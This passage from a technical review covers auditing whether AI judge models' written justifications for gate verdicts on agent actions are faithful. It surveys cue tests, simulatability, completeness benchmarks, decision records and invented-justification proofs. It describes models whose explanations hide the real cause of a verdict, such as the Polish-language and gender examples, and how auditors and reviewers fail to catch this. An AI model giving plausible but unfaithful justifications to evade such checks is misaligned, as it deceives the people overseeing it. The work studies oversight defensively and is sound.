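Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that such tests compare a model's outputs with one another and never examine how the model produced them. The tests therefore measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model's answer and explanation could agree even if different internal processes produced them.

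Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing faithfulness tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely from test to test. An auditor's finding that a judge is "70% faithful" therefore depends on the chosen test as well as the judge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating such tests as an open problem.

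Their own measure, CC-SHAP, leaves the input unchanged. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation, then compares the two. They consider this a step closer to the model's workings but still a measure of self-consistency. A mismatch also doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong. A justification might correctly give the recipient as the reason and repeat the amount only for context, in which case the amount would contribute more to the justification than to the verdict.

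*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which ones affect the output. Its metric measures how closely the causes of the answer match the causes of the explanation. Nobody has established how close the match must be for the explanation to count as faithful, and a company that rents its judge from a developer usually can't run this test.

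The objection matters more when a justification describes a process than when it identifies a fact the verdict depended on. "The judge denied this payment because the recipient was new" is mostly a claim about such a fact, and the auditor can test it by changing the recipient. "The judge compared the recipient with past fraud cases and found a match" describes a process, and changing the facts can cast doubt on that account but can't confirm it.

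### Testing the tests on known answers

To find out whether a faithfulness test works, researchers need explanations that they already know to be true or false. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates them by giving two versions of a model different facts, mainly through the prompt. For example, one version is told that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer. "No, she is a researcher" is then a true explanation of the first version's answer and a false explanation of the second's.

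A good test should give the true explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often each test did this, counting a tie as half, so random scoring would get 0.5. They tried CC-SHAP, the familiar tests that cut short, corrupt, reword or blank out the written reasoning, and a test of whether explanations help a smaller model predict the answer. The four tasks were fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and multi-step questions.

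They report that replacing the reasoning with filler did best overall, but that ranking looks fragile. In detailed results for two models, the filler test scored the true explanation higher in 82% of fact-checking pairs for Qwen2.5-7B but only 28% for Gemma-2-9B. It averaged 49% over all eight combinations of model and task. No test beat chance on all eight, and none reliably beat chance on questions that took several steps.

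Tests that produce a graded score did better than tests that only pass or fail an explanation, partly because a pass-or-fail test often gives both explanations being compared the same result. The detailed results appear to count these ties as failures, since one pass-or-fail test scored zero throughout, so they probably exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of test.

The answer key for these tests has errors too. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly true explanation was more predictable to each altered model than the false one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, perhaps because the edits for analogies contradicted famous facts such as the capital of France. When a test scores poorly on analogies, the cause may therefore be a failed edit rather than a flaw in the test. Most of the explanations were also written for the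 study, which made the differences between them clearer than in text the models wrote themselves.

*LIBERTy* gets known answers differently, by generating texts such as CVs from an explicit causal model. When the researchers change one concept, everything that depends on it changes too, which avoids the contradictory records that simple edits can create. The paper evaluates methods of explaining models, not faithfulness tests, and finds that those methods could be much better.

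An auditor can adapt the Rihanna method to a gate. The auditor instructs one copy of the judge to deny payments to new recipients and another to deny payments made at night. Both should deny a payment made to a new recipient at night. The auditor then swaps their justifications and checks whether the chosen test scores each copy's own justification higher than the swapped one. The auditor should confirm that each copy follows its instruction on payments where the two rules disagree before trusting the result.

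### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that cue tests mistake incomplete accounts for false ones. Any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a model. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning that failed a cue test was faithful according to other metrics. Giving models more room to write also made them mention the cues much more often.

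The distinction between an incomplete justification and a false one is fair, but the agreement of other metrics is weak support for it, because such metrics did poorly against known answers. The distinction also matters less to an auditor than to a researcher. If a gate approves payments because of a "preferred partner" tag and its justification cites only the clean payment history, the history may also have contributed, but the company still needs to know about the tag. It is more accurate to say that the justification omits a factor that changed the verdict than to say that it is false.

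### Whether explanations help predict behavior

The best evidence in favor of models' explanations comes from testing whether they help predict the models' behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that cue tests become less informative as models stop being influenced by the cues. If a tag never changes the verdict, the judge has no influence to disclose. They propose instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

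In their experiment, a model answers a question about a record, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a similar record, first without the explanation and then with it. The second record is a real one that differs from the first in at most two features. If *A* is the predictors' average accuracy, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

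$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, so the NSG is 0.30. A negative score means the explanations make predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of records about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 36.5%). Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Based on the researchers' estimate of the best possible score, this randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall for Qwen3-32B and a seventh for Gemma-3-27B.

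A sensible explanation from any source might help a predictor, so the researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
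| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. The Gemma models had no private reasoning to draw on, so their advantage suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own workings that other models lack. This is evidence against dismissing self-explanations as fabrications. But the advantage is small, because about nine-tenths of the benefit was also available from a model given only the question and the answer.

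The average also hides the 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Nothing in the first explanation suggested that gender mattered.

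NSG averaged 42.8% on the diabetes records but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Within a task, some facts were also harder to explain than others. On breast cancer recurrence, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two records differed in radiation therapy as when they didn't. The degree of malignancy affected the models' answers more, but changing it didn't raise the risk of a misleading explanation. A gate's owner would therefore want separate scores for payments, file deletions and other kinds of action, and for the facts that matter most in each.

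Justifications can score well on average and still omit an important part of the decision rule. In an invented example, an observer correctly predicts 70 of a gate's 100 verdicts without justifications and 85 with them. That gives an NSG of 0.50, higher than that of any model in the study. All 15 remaining errors are on requests written in Polish, which the judge denies regardless of their content. Its justifications for those denials cite large amounts or new recipients and never mention the language. If the auditor's test set had contained no requests in Polish, the score could have been perfect.

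Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The models they tested also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not apply to a model trying to hide something.

### Judge models as graders of justifications

Running altered cases takes time, so a builder may prefer to have a second model grade each justification. Arunkumar found that some judge models could tell whether an explanation's advice would reverse a denial. Recognizing what an explanation has left out seems much harder.

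*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) tested this on decisions about public policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball trades. In its opening example, two responses correctly reject a claim, so both would get full marks if graded only on their verdicts. But one cites a missed deadline, although a valid waiver excuses the delay, while the other accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because it isn't covered.

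Researchers collected 86,784 responses from six open models. A language model extracted the claims in each response's reasoning, and a program compared them with a reference. The reasoning counted as complete only if every required condition was judged correctly, each judgment was supported by the right rules and evidence, the judgments were combined properly, and the decision was correct.

Among correct decisions, the share with incomplete reasoning ranged from 25% to 77% and averaged 40%. Failures to cite the right rules contributed the most. The standard is stricter than asking for one sufficient reason. For example, a response that refuses a 12,000 payment because of the amount alone could count as incomplete if the reference also required a judgment about the payee. But ignoring failures to cover and combine all the conditions lowered the average only to 36%.

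Telling the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence reduced the share by just 1 to 2 points on average. A similar request helped Arunkumar's small models far more, but his recourse test only checked which facts an explanation cited. Zhao and colleagues also require a correct judgment and proper support for each condition, which an instruction to be thorough doesn't provide.

The researchers then gave 15 judge models a detailed grading guide and asked for the probability that each response was complete. They also tested three existing reward models, which score responses with a single number. The table shows some of these evaluators' AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The last row is a model that the researchers trained on their own completeness labels.

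| Evaluator | All responses | Correct decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Trained on completeness labels | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The scores in the first column overstate how well judges assess justifications. A wrong decision always counts as incomplete, so a judge can score well just by spotting wrong decisions. Among correct decisions, none of the 18 existing evaluators scored above 0.57. Anyone who wants a judge to check justifications should therefore test it on correct decisions.

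Llama-3.1-70B accepted 98% of the complete responses but caught only 10% of the incomplete ones. If 40% of a gate's justifications were incomplete, about 38% of those that a judge with these rates approved would be incomplete. The specially trained model caught 34% of the incomplete responses and accepted 84% of the complete ones. At those rates, about 34% of the approved justifications would still be incomplete.

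Three experts reviewed a sample of responses, and their combined judgments matched the automatic labels on 87% of them. The trained model scored 0.67 among correct decisions when measured against the experts' labels, so errors in the automatic labels don't explain its advantage over other evaluators.

Completeness is also different from faithfulness, as Zhao and colleagues recognize. A model could decide to refuse an application because of the applicant's name, then work through every condition without a mistake. Its reasoning would be complete but would still hide the cause of the refusal.

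### What each result can support

Two tests can give different results for the same judge and both be correct. The gate that denies requests in Polish would score well on a prediction test but fail a cue test in which the auditor translated the request. Human approval doesn't resolve the difference, because people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues report.

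| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readers find the justifications convincing | They are plausible | What caused the verdicts |
| Justifications mention influential facts more often than harmless ones | Their choice of facts carries information about the verdicts | Whether a particular justification is complete |
| The same words or internal parts drive the verdict and the text | The two are consistent | Whether the text describes the process correctly |
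| Justifications help observers predict verdicts | They are useful, on average, for cases like those tested | Single verdicts, and facts the test never varied |
| A judge model rates a justification complete | Very little, unless that judge has caught known omissions in similar cases | What caused the verdict |
| Changing a cited fact changes this verdict more often than harmless edits do | That fact influenced this verdict | Whether other facts did too |
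| A cue changes the verdict and the justification omits it | The justification leaves out a real influence | Whether the reasons it does give are false |

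## Building the justification from the decision record

A builder can make the gate save everything it used to reach a verdict and write the justification from that record. An auditor can then check each sentence of the justification against a specific entry in the record.

For the earlier 12,000 payment to a new payee, which had no second approval, the work goes in this order:

1. **Fix the facts.** The gate saves the values it will decide on, with the source and arrival time of each. The amount comes from the request, the payee's status from the supplier register and the missing approval from the approvals system.
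2. **Run a versioned rule.** The gate applies version 14 of its rules and saves that number.
3. **Store which rules fired.** The rules on large amounts and new payees both matched, so the record lists both.
4. **Compute what would change the verdict.** The gate reruns the rules on altered facts and saves a combination that leads to an approval, such as an amount of 10,000 with a second approval.
5. **Write the text from the record.** A template or a language model turns the saved entries into prose, without any other information about the case.
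6. **Check each sentence.** Software or a person matches every sentence to an entry and removes any that has none.

If the writer added "to protect the company from fraud", the last step would remove it, because the record doesn't include the purpose of the rules. This step matters even when a model receives the computed reasons. In Arunkumar's tests, providing those reasons greatly improved the explanations but didn't make all of them correct.

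### Replaying a decision

The same record allows replay, which means running the decision rule again on the recorded facts to reproduce the verdict. If the replay gives a different verdict, the record is wrong or incomplete, and so is any justification based on it.

Replaying a decision requires every original input, including the time. A gate might allow a refund on day 80 under the retailer's rule against refunds more than 90 days after the order. An auditor who replayed the case on day 100 with the current date would get a denial.

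*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate for companies' agents that saves each verdict with the time of evaluation and a hash of the rules, a short fingerprint computed from their text. Given the same facts, rules, thresholds and evaluation time, the gate always returns the same verdict, reasons and matched rules.

The gate also links its records so that an auditor can detect later edits. The hash $h_i$ of record $R_i$ depends on the hash before it:

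$$h_i=\text{SHA256}(h_{i-1}\,\|\,R_i)$$

Changing an old record invalidates every later hash. Someone who controlled the whole store could recompute the chain, so the company needs to keep a recent hash outside the store.

A judge model is much harder to replay, because its developer can change it without changing its name. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested GPT-5.4 on 58 scenarios about an invented insurance policy. The model got 96.6% right in March 2026 and 100% in April, with the same prompt and model name. Simpson, Kozak and Doake work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine as an alternative to such models. A builder who can't get the March model back should at least save its answers, so that an auditor can replay every step that follows an answer.

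### Separating reading from deciding

Many cases arrive partly as prose, which has to be turned into facts. VERDICT, a system for matching patients to clinical trials, uses a language model for this step and a solver to make the decision. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT's design and results.

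The language model breaks a trial's criteria into small conditions and looks for each one in the patient's record. It marks a value as observed if a passage supports it, as imputed if a written policy on missing information supplies it, and otherwise as unresolved. The patient is eligible if the trial's requirements (*φ*) are consistent with the observed and imputed values (*S*). A missing blood test that no policy covers therefore doesn't exclude a patient, but the rationale lists it as an assumption.

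If a patient isn't eligible, the solver finds the smallest set of values in *S* that would have to change for the patient to become eligible. This set includes at least one member of every minimal sufficient reason for the refusal, which is the condition for recourse in the payment example. A language model then puts the results into prose but can't alter the verdict.

This separation didn't reduce accuracy. On 363 pairs of patients and trials, with GPT-5-mini as the reader, VERDICT scored 0.83 on F1 (which combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The best system that used only a language model scored 0.78. A clinician who compared rationales without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's in 24 of 32 comparisons and a competitor's in 3.

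The researchers also tested whether language-model matchers would accept patients they had refused after the stated reasons for refusal were edited out of the patients' records. The best matcher accepted 65% of these patients and the worst accepted 27%. Faulty edits may explain some of the remaining refusals, since a clinician considered only about 80% of a sample of the edits valid.

VERDICT's solver guarantees a reversal in every such case, but only in the logical version of the case. If someone edits the patient's actual record, the language model has to read it again and may extract something different.

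### Running the altered case through the same gate

The gate that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built avoids most of the reading problem, because requests arrive as fixed fields such as the operation, the destination and the type of data. If any matching rule denies the action, the gate denies it. Otherwise, the gate escalates the action if a rule requires review, required evidence is missing or no rule matches. It allows all other actions.

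The decision record shows whether a case was escalated because evidence was missing or because a rule required review. For example, a software release with an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing it still goes to a person, because one rule requires review of every production release. The justification "Escalated because of missing evidence" would sound reasonable but be false.

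The gate tests what would change a verdict by altering the request and running it through the same decision function. In one example, it allows an action, escalates it when the supporting evidence is removed, and denies it if the action would send secret data outside the company. Before adopting a draft set of rules, a company can also run saved cases through it to see which verdicts would change.

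The gate was 98.9% accurate on 60,000 synthetic cases and never wrongly allowed an action, but the benchmark's correct answers followed the same logic as the gate. A harder test used 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law, which two people labeled independently, agreeing on every one. The gate matched their labels in 80% of cases and Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched them in 97%, and neither wrongly allowed an action.

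All 30 of the gate's errors were needless escalations. Two ordinary policy engines with equivalent rules had the same accuracy and made the same type of error, so the rules were probably too cautious. A justification that named the rule behind one of these escalations would have been faithful and would have shown an engineer which rule to loosen.

### Checking an agent's explanation as a set of claims

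Agents often attach their own explanation to an action. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, replace most of that written explanation with a form. The agent fills in the purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the risk level and several other fields. A server then compares these claims with the proposed tool call and with facts it holds independently, such as the user's request and the current policy.

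Each comparison has one of four results. A match raises no objection. A hard contradiction, such as the wrong tool or target, leads to denial. A soft problem, such as understated risk, leads to escalation, and so does an unknown result, where the server lacks the fact it needs. High-risk actions go to a person even if everything matches. The form can make the gate stricter but never more lenient, and free-text summaries don't affect the verdict.

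For quantities, the server checks that

$$\text{amount in the call}\le\text{amount claimed}\le\text{amount authorized}$$

Suppose a user authorizes an export of up to 100 records and the agent claims it will export at most 50. A call to export 40 records passes, but a call to export 60 contradicts the claim. A claim of 150 would exceed what the user authorized.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios covering eight kinds of task. Each kind had one scenario in which everything agreed and 16 with a defect, such as outdated evidence. They compared the full check with three weaker versions.

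| What the gate checks | Scenarios with the specified verdict |
|---|---|
| Any explanation is present | 15% |
| The form is filled in correctly | 32% |
| The claimed tool, target and amounts match the call | 55% |
| Every claim matches the server's facts | 100% |

The scenarios and the full check follow the same specification, so the 100% shows only that the software implements that specification. The other rows are more useful to a builder because they show how many defects a gate would miss if it accepted prose or checked only the form.

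Agents also have to fill in the form correctly. When four language models tried, the gate reached the specified verdict in 71 of 96 first attempts, and in 66 of 96 after feedback and another try.

The gate saves the results of 18 comparisons, so its justification can name the exact mismatch behind a denial. An auditor can replay the comparisons as long as the company can still retrieve the facts behind the saved hashes. But the claims describe the action, not the agent's motive, so an agent could fill in every field accurately and still have chosen the tool for a reason that no field covers.

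### Checking the finished text

A written justification can contain an error even when a solver reached the verdict. In a published example, VERDICT correctly finds a 10-year-old boy eligible for a sleep apnea trial. Its rationale says he meets the criterion of a stable medical history with no relevant change in medication, but later lists changes in medication among the points to confirm at his visit. Two other systems that read the same record found no information about his medication. The mistake may have come from the extraction or the wording, but comparing each sentence with the record would have caught the conflict.

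A judge model leaves no record of why it reached a verdict, but software can test a sentence in a draft justification by running the model again. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, did this for models that play a survival game. Their system, FAX, splits a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the state of the game. If the draft attributes an action to a nearby piece of iron, removing the iron should change the action. FAX deletes or rewrites claims that fail and doesn't present inconclusive ones as verified.

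Another language model tested each explanation by using it to predict what the player would do in five altered situations. Its predictions were right 46% of the time with FAX's explanations and 17% without the verification step. Asking the model that wrote the explanation to reflect on and revise its draft raised the figure only to 18%, so builders shouldn't rely on a model to check its own explanations.

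FAX used about 38,700 tokens (pieces of text) per question, compared with 14,900 without verification. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the same number of extra runs would have helped if they hadn't targeted specific claims. On three well-known datasets about people, FAX scored 0.70, while a language model with no access to the model it was explaining scored 0.74, probably because it could guess the answers from general knowledge.

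For a gate, the equivalent is to rerun the judge with a known recipient before releasing the sentence "Denied because the recipient is new". This tests whether the new recipient was necessary for the denial, so noise and overlapping causes can make the result misleading here too.

Builders also need to choose the right record to check against. An agent's log can be very long, so a builder may summarize it first and write the explanation from the summary. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making this summary. In the paper's own method, a language model proposes each entry with a pointer to the log, and software discards entries without a valid pointer. In the other, a language model fills in the whole summary at once.

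They tested both methods on logs that a person had annotated, counting any mistake about a requirement as a failure. Summaries from their own method captured 82% of the requirements correctly, compared with 6% for the other method. Yet a human rater considered 90% of the narratives written from the less accurate summaries at least partly faithful to those summaries.

The rater also found 87% of the same narratives at least partly faithful to the log, but only 48% included the essential information, compared with 94% of narratives based on the better summaries. The poor summaries had mostly caused omissions, which nobody could detect by comparing a narrative with its summary. A justification should therefore cite the original log entries. Even then, as Vineis and colleagues stress, it can explain only what the system logged.

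### When a language model supplies the facts

One objection to these designs is that they move the problem to an earlier step. Suppose a gate uses a language model to check whether an invoice matches the purchase order, and the model answers "no" because the invoice is in Polish. A written rule then denies the payment. The record contains "The invoice doesn't match the order", but the payment was denied because of the invoice's language.

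VERDICT's errors give some idea of the size of the problem. The system disagreed with the benchmark on 59 of the 363 pairs.

| Source of the disagreement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Filling in missing information differently from the benchmark | 31 |
| The benchmark used a looser standard than strict eligibility | 14 |
| Misreading the criteria | 10 |
| Criteria that a patient's record can't settle | 3 |
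| Incomplete description of the trial | 1 |

Misreading affected under 3% of verdicts, but decisions about missing information affected almost 9%. VERDICT's list of imputed values and assumptions lets a reader find and challenge those decisions. But it takes a cue test to find out whether an irrelevant detail swayed the extraction, because an error count can't show this.

A language model may also write the rules. Simpson and colleagues use one to turn legal texts into rules that a solver then runs. They guarantee that the solver runs the rules correctly, but not that the system found all the relevant law or that the model translated it properly. Their engine got all 225 benchmark scenarios right, which was expected because the same rules defined the correct answers. They rely on test cases from subject experts to check newly written rules.

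Structured requests don't fully remove the problem either. In VeriWeave Govern, a scoring model rates each piece of evidence on features such as its authority and whether it is current, and the gate rejects anything that scores below a threshold. A reason such as "The change ticket was not acceptable" would leave the score unexplained, as with the violence filter.

The designs only partly address this objection, by narrowing what the auditor has to explain. It is easier to work out why a model found that an invoice didn't match an order than why it denied a payment. The auditor can read the passage the model relied on, compare it with the order, and translate the invoice to see whether the model's answer changes.

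### When a judge model cites a rule

A builder who needs a judge model to reach the verdict can still give it rules to cite. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) introduces LEDGER, which supplements the official policy with a "playbook" of about ten rules learned from the judge's mistakes on up to 480 labeled examples. Exceptions come before violations, and each rule includes the conditions under which it doesn't apply. The judge returns a one-sentence rationale, the labels of the rules it applied and a verdict.

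The playbook raised accuracy from 60% to 69% on hate speech and from 75% to 86% on unfair contract terms. Across the main tests, the judge cited at least one rule in 88% to almost 100% of its verdicts.

LEDGER also tracks how often the judge is right when it cites each rule. On the hate speech training examples, the judge was right in 42 of the 47 cases where it cited one rule, but in only 30 of the 63 where it cited another. An engineer can use these counts to decide which rule to rewrite, which would be difficult with free-text reasons.

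But a citation doesn't show that the rule determined the verdict, and Badhe and Tiwari describe the citations as self-reported. In their results, the judge cited one hate speech rule 67 times, but in at least 49 of those cases it had reached the same verdict before it had a playbook, so it didn't need the rule to reach that verdict. The citations may still be accurate, because the rule may repeat grounds that the official policy already supplied.

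Badhe and Tiwari report that editing or removing a rule mainly changed the verdicts that had cited it. This is better evidence than the citations alone that the cited rules influenced the verdicts. An auditor can apply the same test to a single verdict by deleting the cited rule, running the judge several times and comparing the results with those from deleting an uncited rule. If a passage in the official policy addresses the same issue as the cited rule, the auditor should remove that passage as well.

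A builder can avoid this problem by having a program compute the verdict from the judge's findings, as MetaPermit does, though the findings still need testing.

### When no exact rule fits

Some gate decisions are also hard to write as exact rules, such as whether "Clean up the PR" gives permission to overwrite shared code history. VeriWeave Govern escalates any action that no rule covers. "No rule covers this action" is a faithful justification, but each escalation takes up a person's time. The fallback is still worth having because without it the gate wrongly allowed about 13% of the synthetic cases.

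The other designs are also incomplete. VERDICT doesn't require its reader to extract every part of a trial's criteria, such as how strong the evidence for a condition must be. Zhu and Wang can't verify an agent's claim that it is certain, so they ignore it when deciding whether to allow an action. LEDGER handles vague policies best, but its explanations depend on the judge's own report of which rules it used.

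A gate can combine these methods if it records which one decided each case. For a case that no rule covers, the justification might read: "No written rule decided this request. A judge model denied it and gave the following reason, which nobody has tested." Without that label, a reader might trust the judge's reason as much as one computed from a rule.

| Kind of gate | Best source for the text | What remains unproven |
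|---|---|---|
| Written rules applied to structured facts | The saved facts, the rules that fired and the recomputed changes | Whether the facts are correct and the rules do what the company intended |
| A language model extracts facts and a program decides | The same record, with the passage behind each extracted fact | What led the model to extract each value |
| A server checks an agent's claims | The result of each comparison | Why the agent chose the action, and whether the server's facts are correct |
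| A scoring model with a cut-off | The saved inputs, the score and the results of rerunning altered cases | Whether changes that nobody tried matter more |
| A judge model that cites rules | The cited rules, with the results of removing each one | Whether details outside the rules influenced the verdict |
| A judge model without rules | The claims that survived reruns on altered cases | The influence of anything the reruns didn't vary |

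## Planning an audit and reporting its result

An audit plan should start with what the auditor can access, because that limits what the audit can conclude. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by the material they can obtain, not by their institution. A company that runs a gate on a rented model usually has the prompts, the logs and the agent's tool calls, but not the model's weights. An outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats logs, source code and documentation as a separate kind of access, because permission to inspect a model's weights doesn't include them.

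| The auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications and verdicts | Whether they contradict one another | Whether any single justification is true |
| Repeated queries | How noisy the verdicts are, and whether a chosen fact changes them | The influence of facts nobody changed |
| The rules and logs | The exact reasons for a verdict based on written rules, which layer decided and what it knew at the time | What swayed a judge model |
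| The model's internals | Whether the same inputs or internal parts drive the verdict and the text | How close that match must be for the text to count as faithful |

An auditor with only the weights couldn't tell whether a payment history had arrived before the gate decided, so auditors should ask for the logs even when the developer offers access to the model.

### The bouncer problem

An auditor who sees one justification at a time can't detect a well-made false one. Le Merrer and Trédan prove this in *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), using the example of a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but gives them acceptable reasons.

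In one proof, a company uses a forbidden fact to make a decision about a person. It then invents a second rule that uses only permitted facts and gives the same verdict, and presents that rule as its explanation. Such a rule always exists. If the person was refused, for example, the rule could refuse anyone with exactly the same permitted facts and accept everyone else. Half of all possible rules based on permitted facts would work, because every rule that accepts this person has an opposite that refuses them. The person can check that the stated fact is true and that it fits the verdict, and both checks will pass.

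Comparing several cases can reveal that a justification was invented. In the made-up example below, a gate denies every payment that a contractor requests, but its justifications mention only the recipient and the amount.

| Case | Requester | Recipient | Amount | Verdict | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Contractor | New | 300 | Deny | The recipient is new. |
| B | Contractor | Known | 900 | Deny | The amount is above 500. |
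| C | Employee | New | 300 | Allow | None |

Cases A and B fit a rule against new recipients and amounts above 500. But the gate allowed case C, which has the same type of recipient and the same amount as case A. No rule based only on recipient type and amount could produce both verdicts. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair, and prove that at least one such pair exists whenever a forbidden fact can change the decision.

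Finding a pair can take many queries. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data and swapped sensitive features between real applicants' profiles. Swapping employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status all at once changed 4.25% of decisions. Swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. If each swap has a probability *p* of exposing the hidden factor, the number of swaps needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

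$$n=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For 99% confidence, an auditor needs about 106 swaps for all four features and 1,703 for sex and marital status. The paper's figures of 160 and 2,555 correspond to 99.9% confidence, not the 99% it states. With a noisy judge model, the auditor might need to run both versions of each case 20 times, for a total of about 4,200 runs for all four features or 68,000 for sex and marital status. Testing borderline cases should reveal a hidden factor sooner. But a provider can limit queries, and an auditor who finds no incoherent pair hasn't proved that none exists.

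### Explanations from an interested party

A provider can also mislead without inventing a rule. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan that the applicant wants to contest. In adversarial settings, the company supplying the explanation has an interest in making the decision hard to challenge.

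The company can pick the explanation method and baseline that suit it, much as a lender can when choosing reason codes. On German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. They also trained two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions in a diabetes dataset. The models' SHAP explanations differed even for a patient who received the same prediction from both.

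They conclude that an examiner who can query a system should ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly. This is good advice for finding out whether a gate treats contractors unfairly. But if engineers and agents act on the justifications, the company also needs to know whether the justifications are accurate. The auditor can still follow part of the advice by choosing the cases and edits independently instead of relying on the vendor's demonstration.

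### Whether readers catch wrong verdicts

Having people read the justifications and flag any that look wrong would be cheaper but would probably work poorly. Most recent experiments suggest that explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it is right.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 25 people per condition to judge AI answers to engineering entrance-exam problems. Half of those answers were also wrong.

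| Study | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Kim and colleagues | An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Kim and colleagues | An explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Palod and colleagues | An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
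| Palod and colleagues | The model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In both studies, a one-sided explanation increased acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. Sources and opposing arguments helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. However, each figure for wrong answers in the smaller study is based on only about 100 judgments, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

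Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. In the larger study, people accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Using a language model to tidy up a judge's rationale may therefore remove contradictions that help people spot errors.

Palod and colleagues also found that readers preferred an account by a model that hadn't produced the answer, which bears directly on faithfulness. They had a second model write the arguments for the first model's answers. People said 83% of the time that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the first model's actual reasoning.

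In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or students' grades with help from GPT-4o. Explanations led people to follow the model more often but didn't make them more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

Explanations may do less harm when people can easily check the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with the supporting documents one click away. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts. But 55% to 57% of people who saw an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who saw none.

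Explanations clearly helped people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). People answering questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test, recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors when they saw its explanations, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its predictions. LSAT questions usually contain everything a reader needs to check an argument, whereas a reviewer checking the justification for a gate's verdict also needs to see the record.

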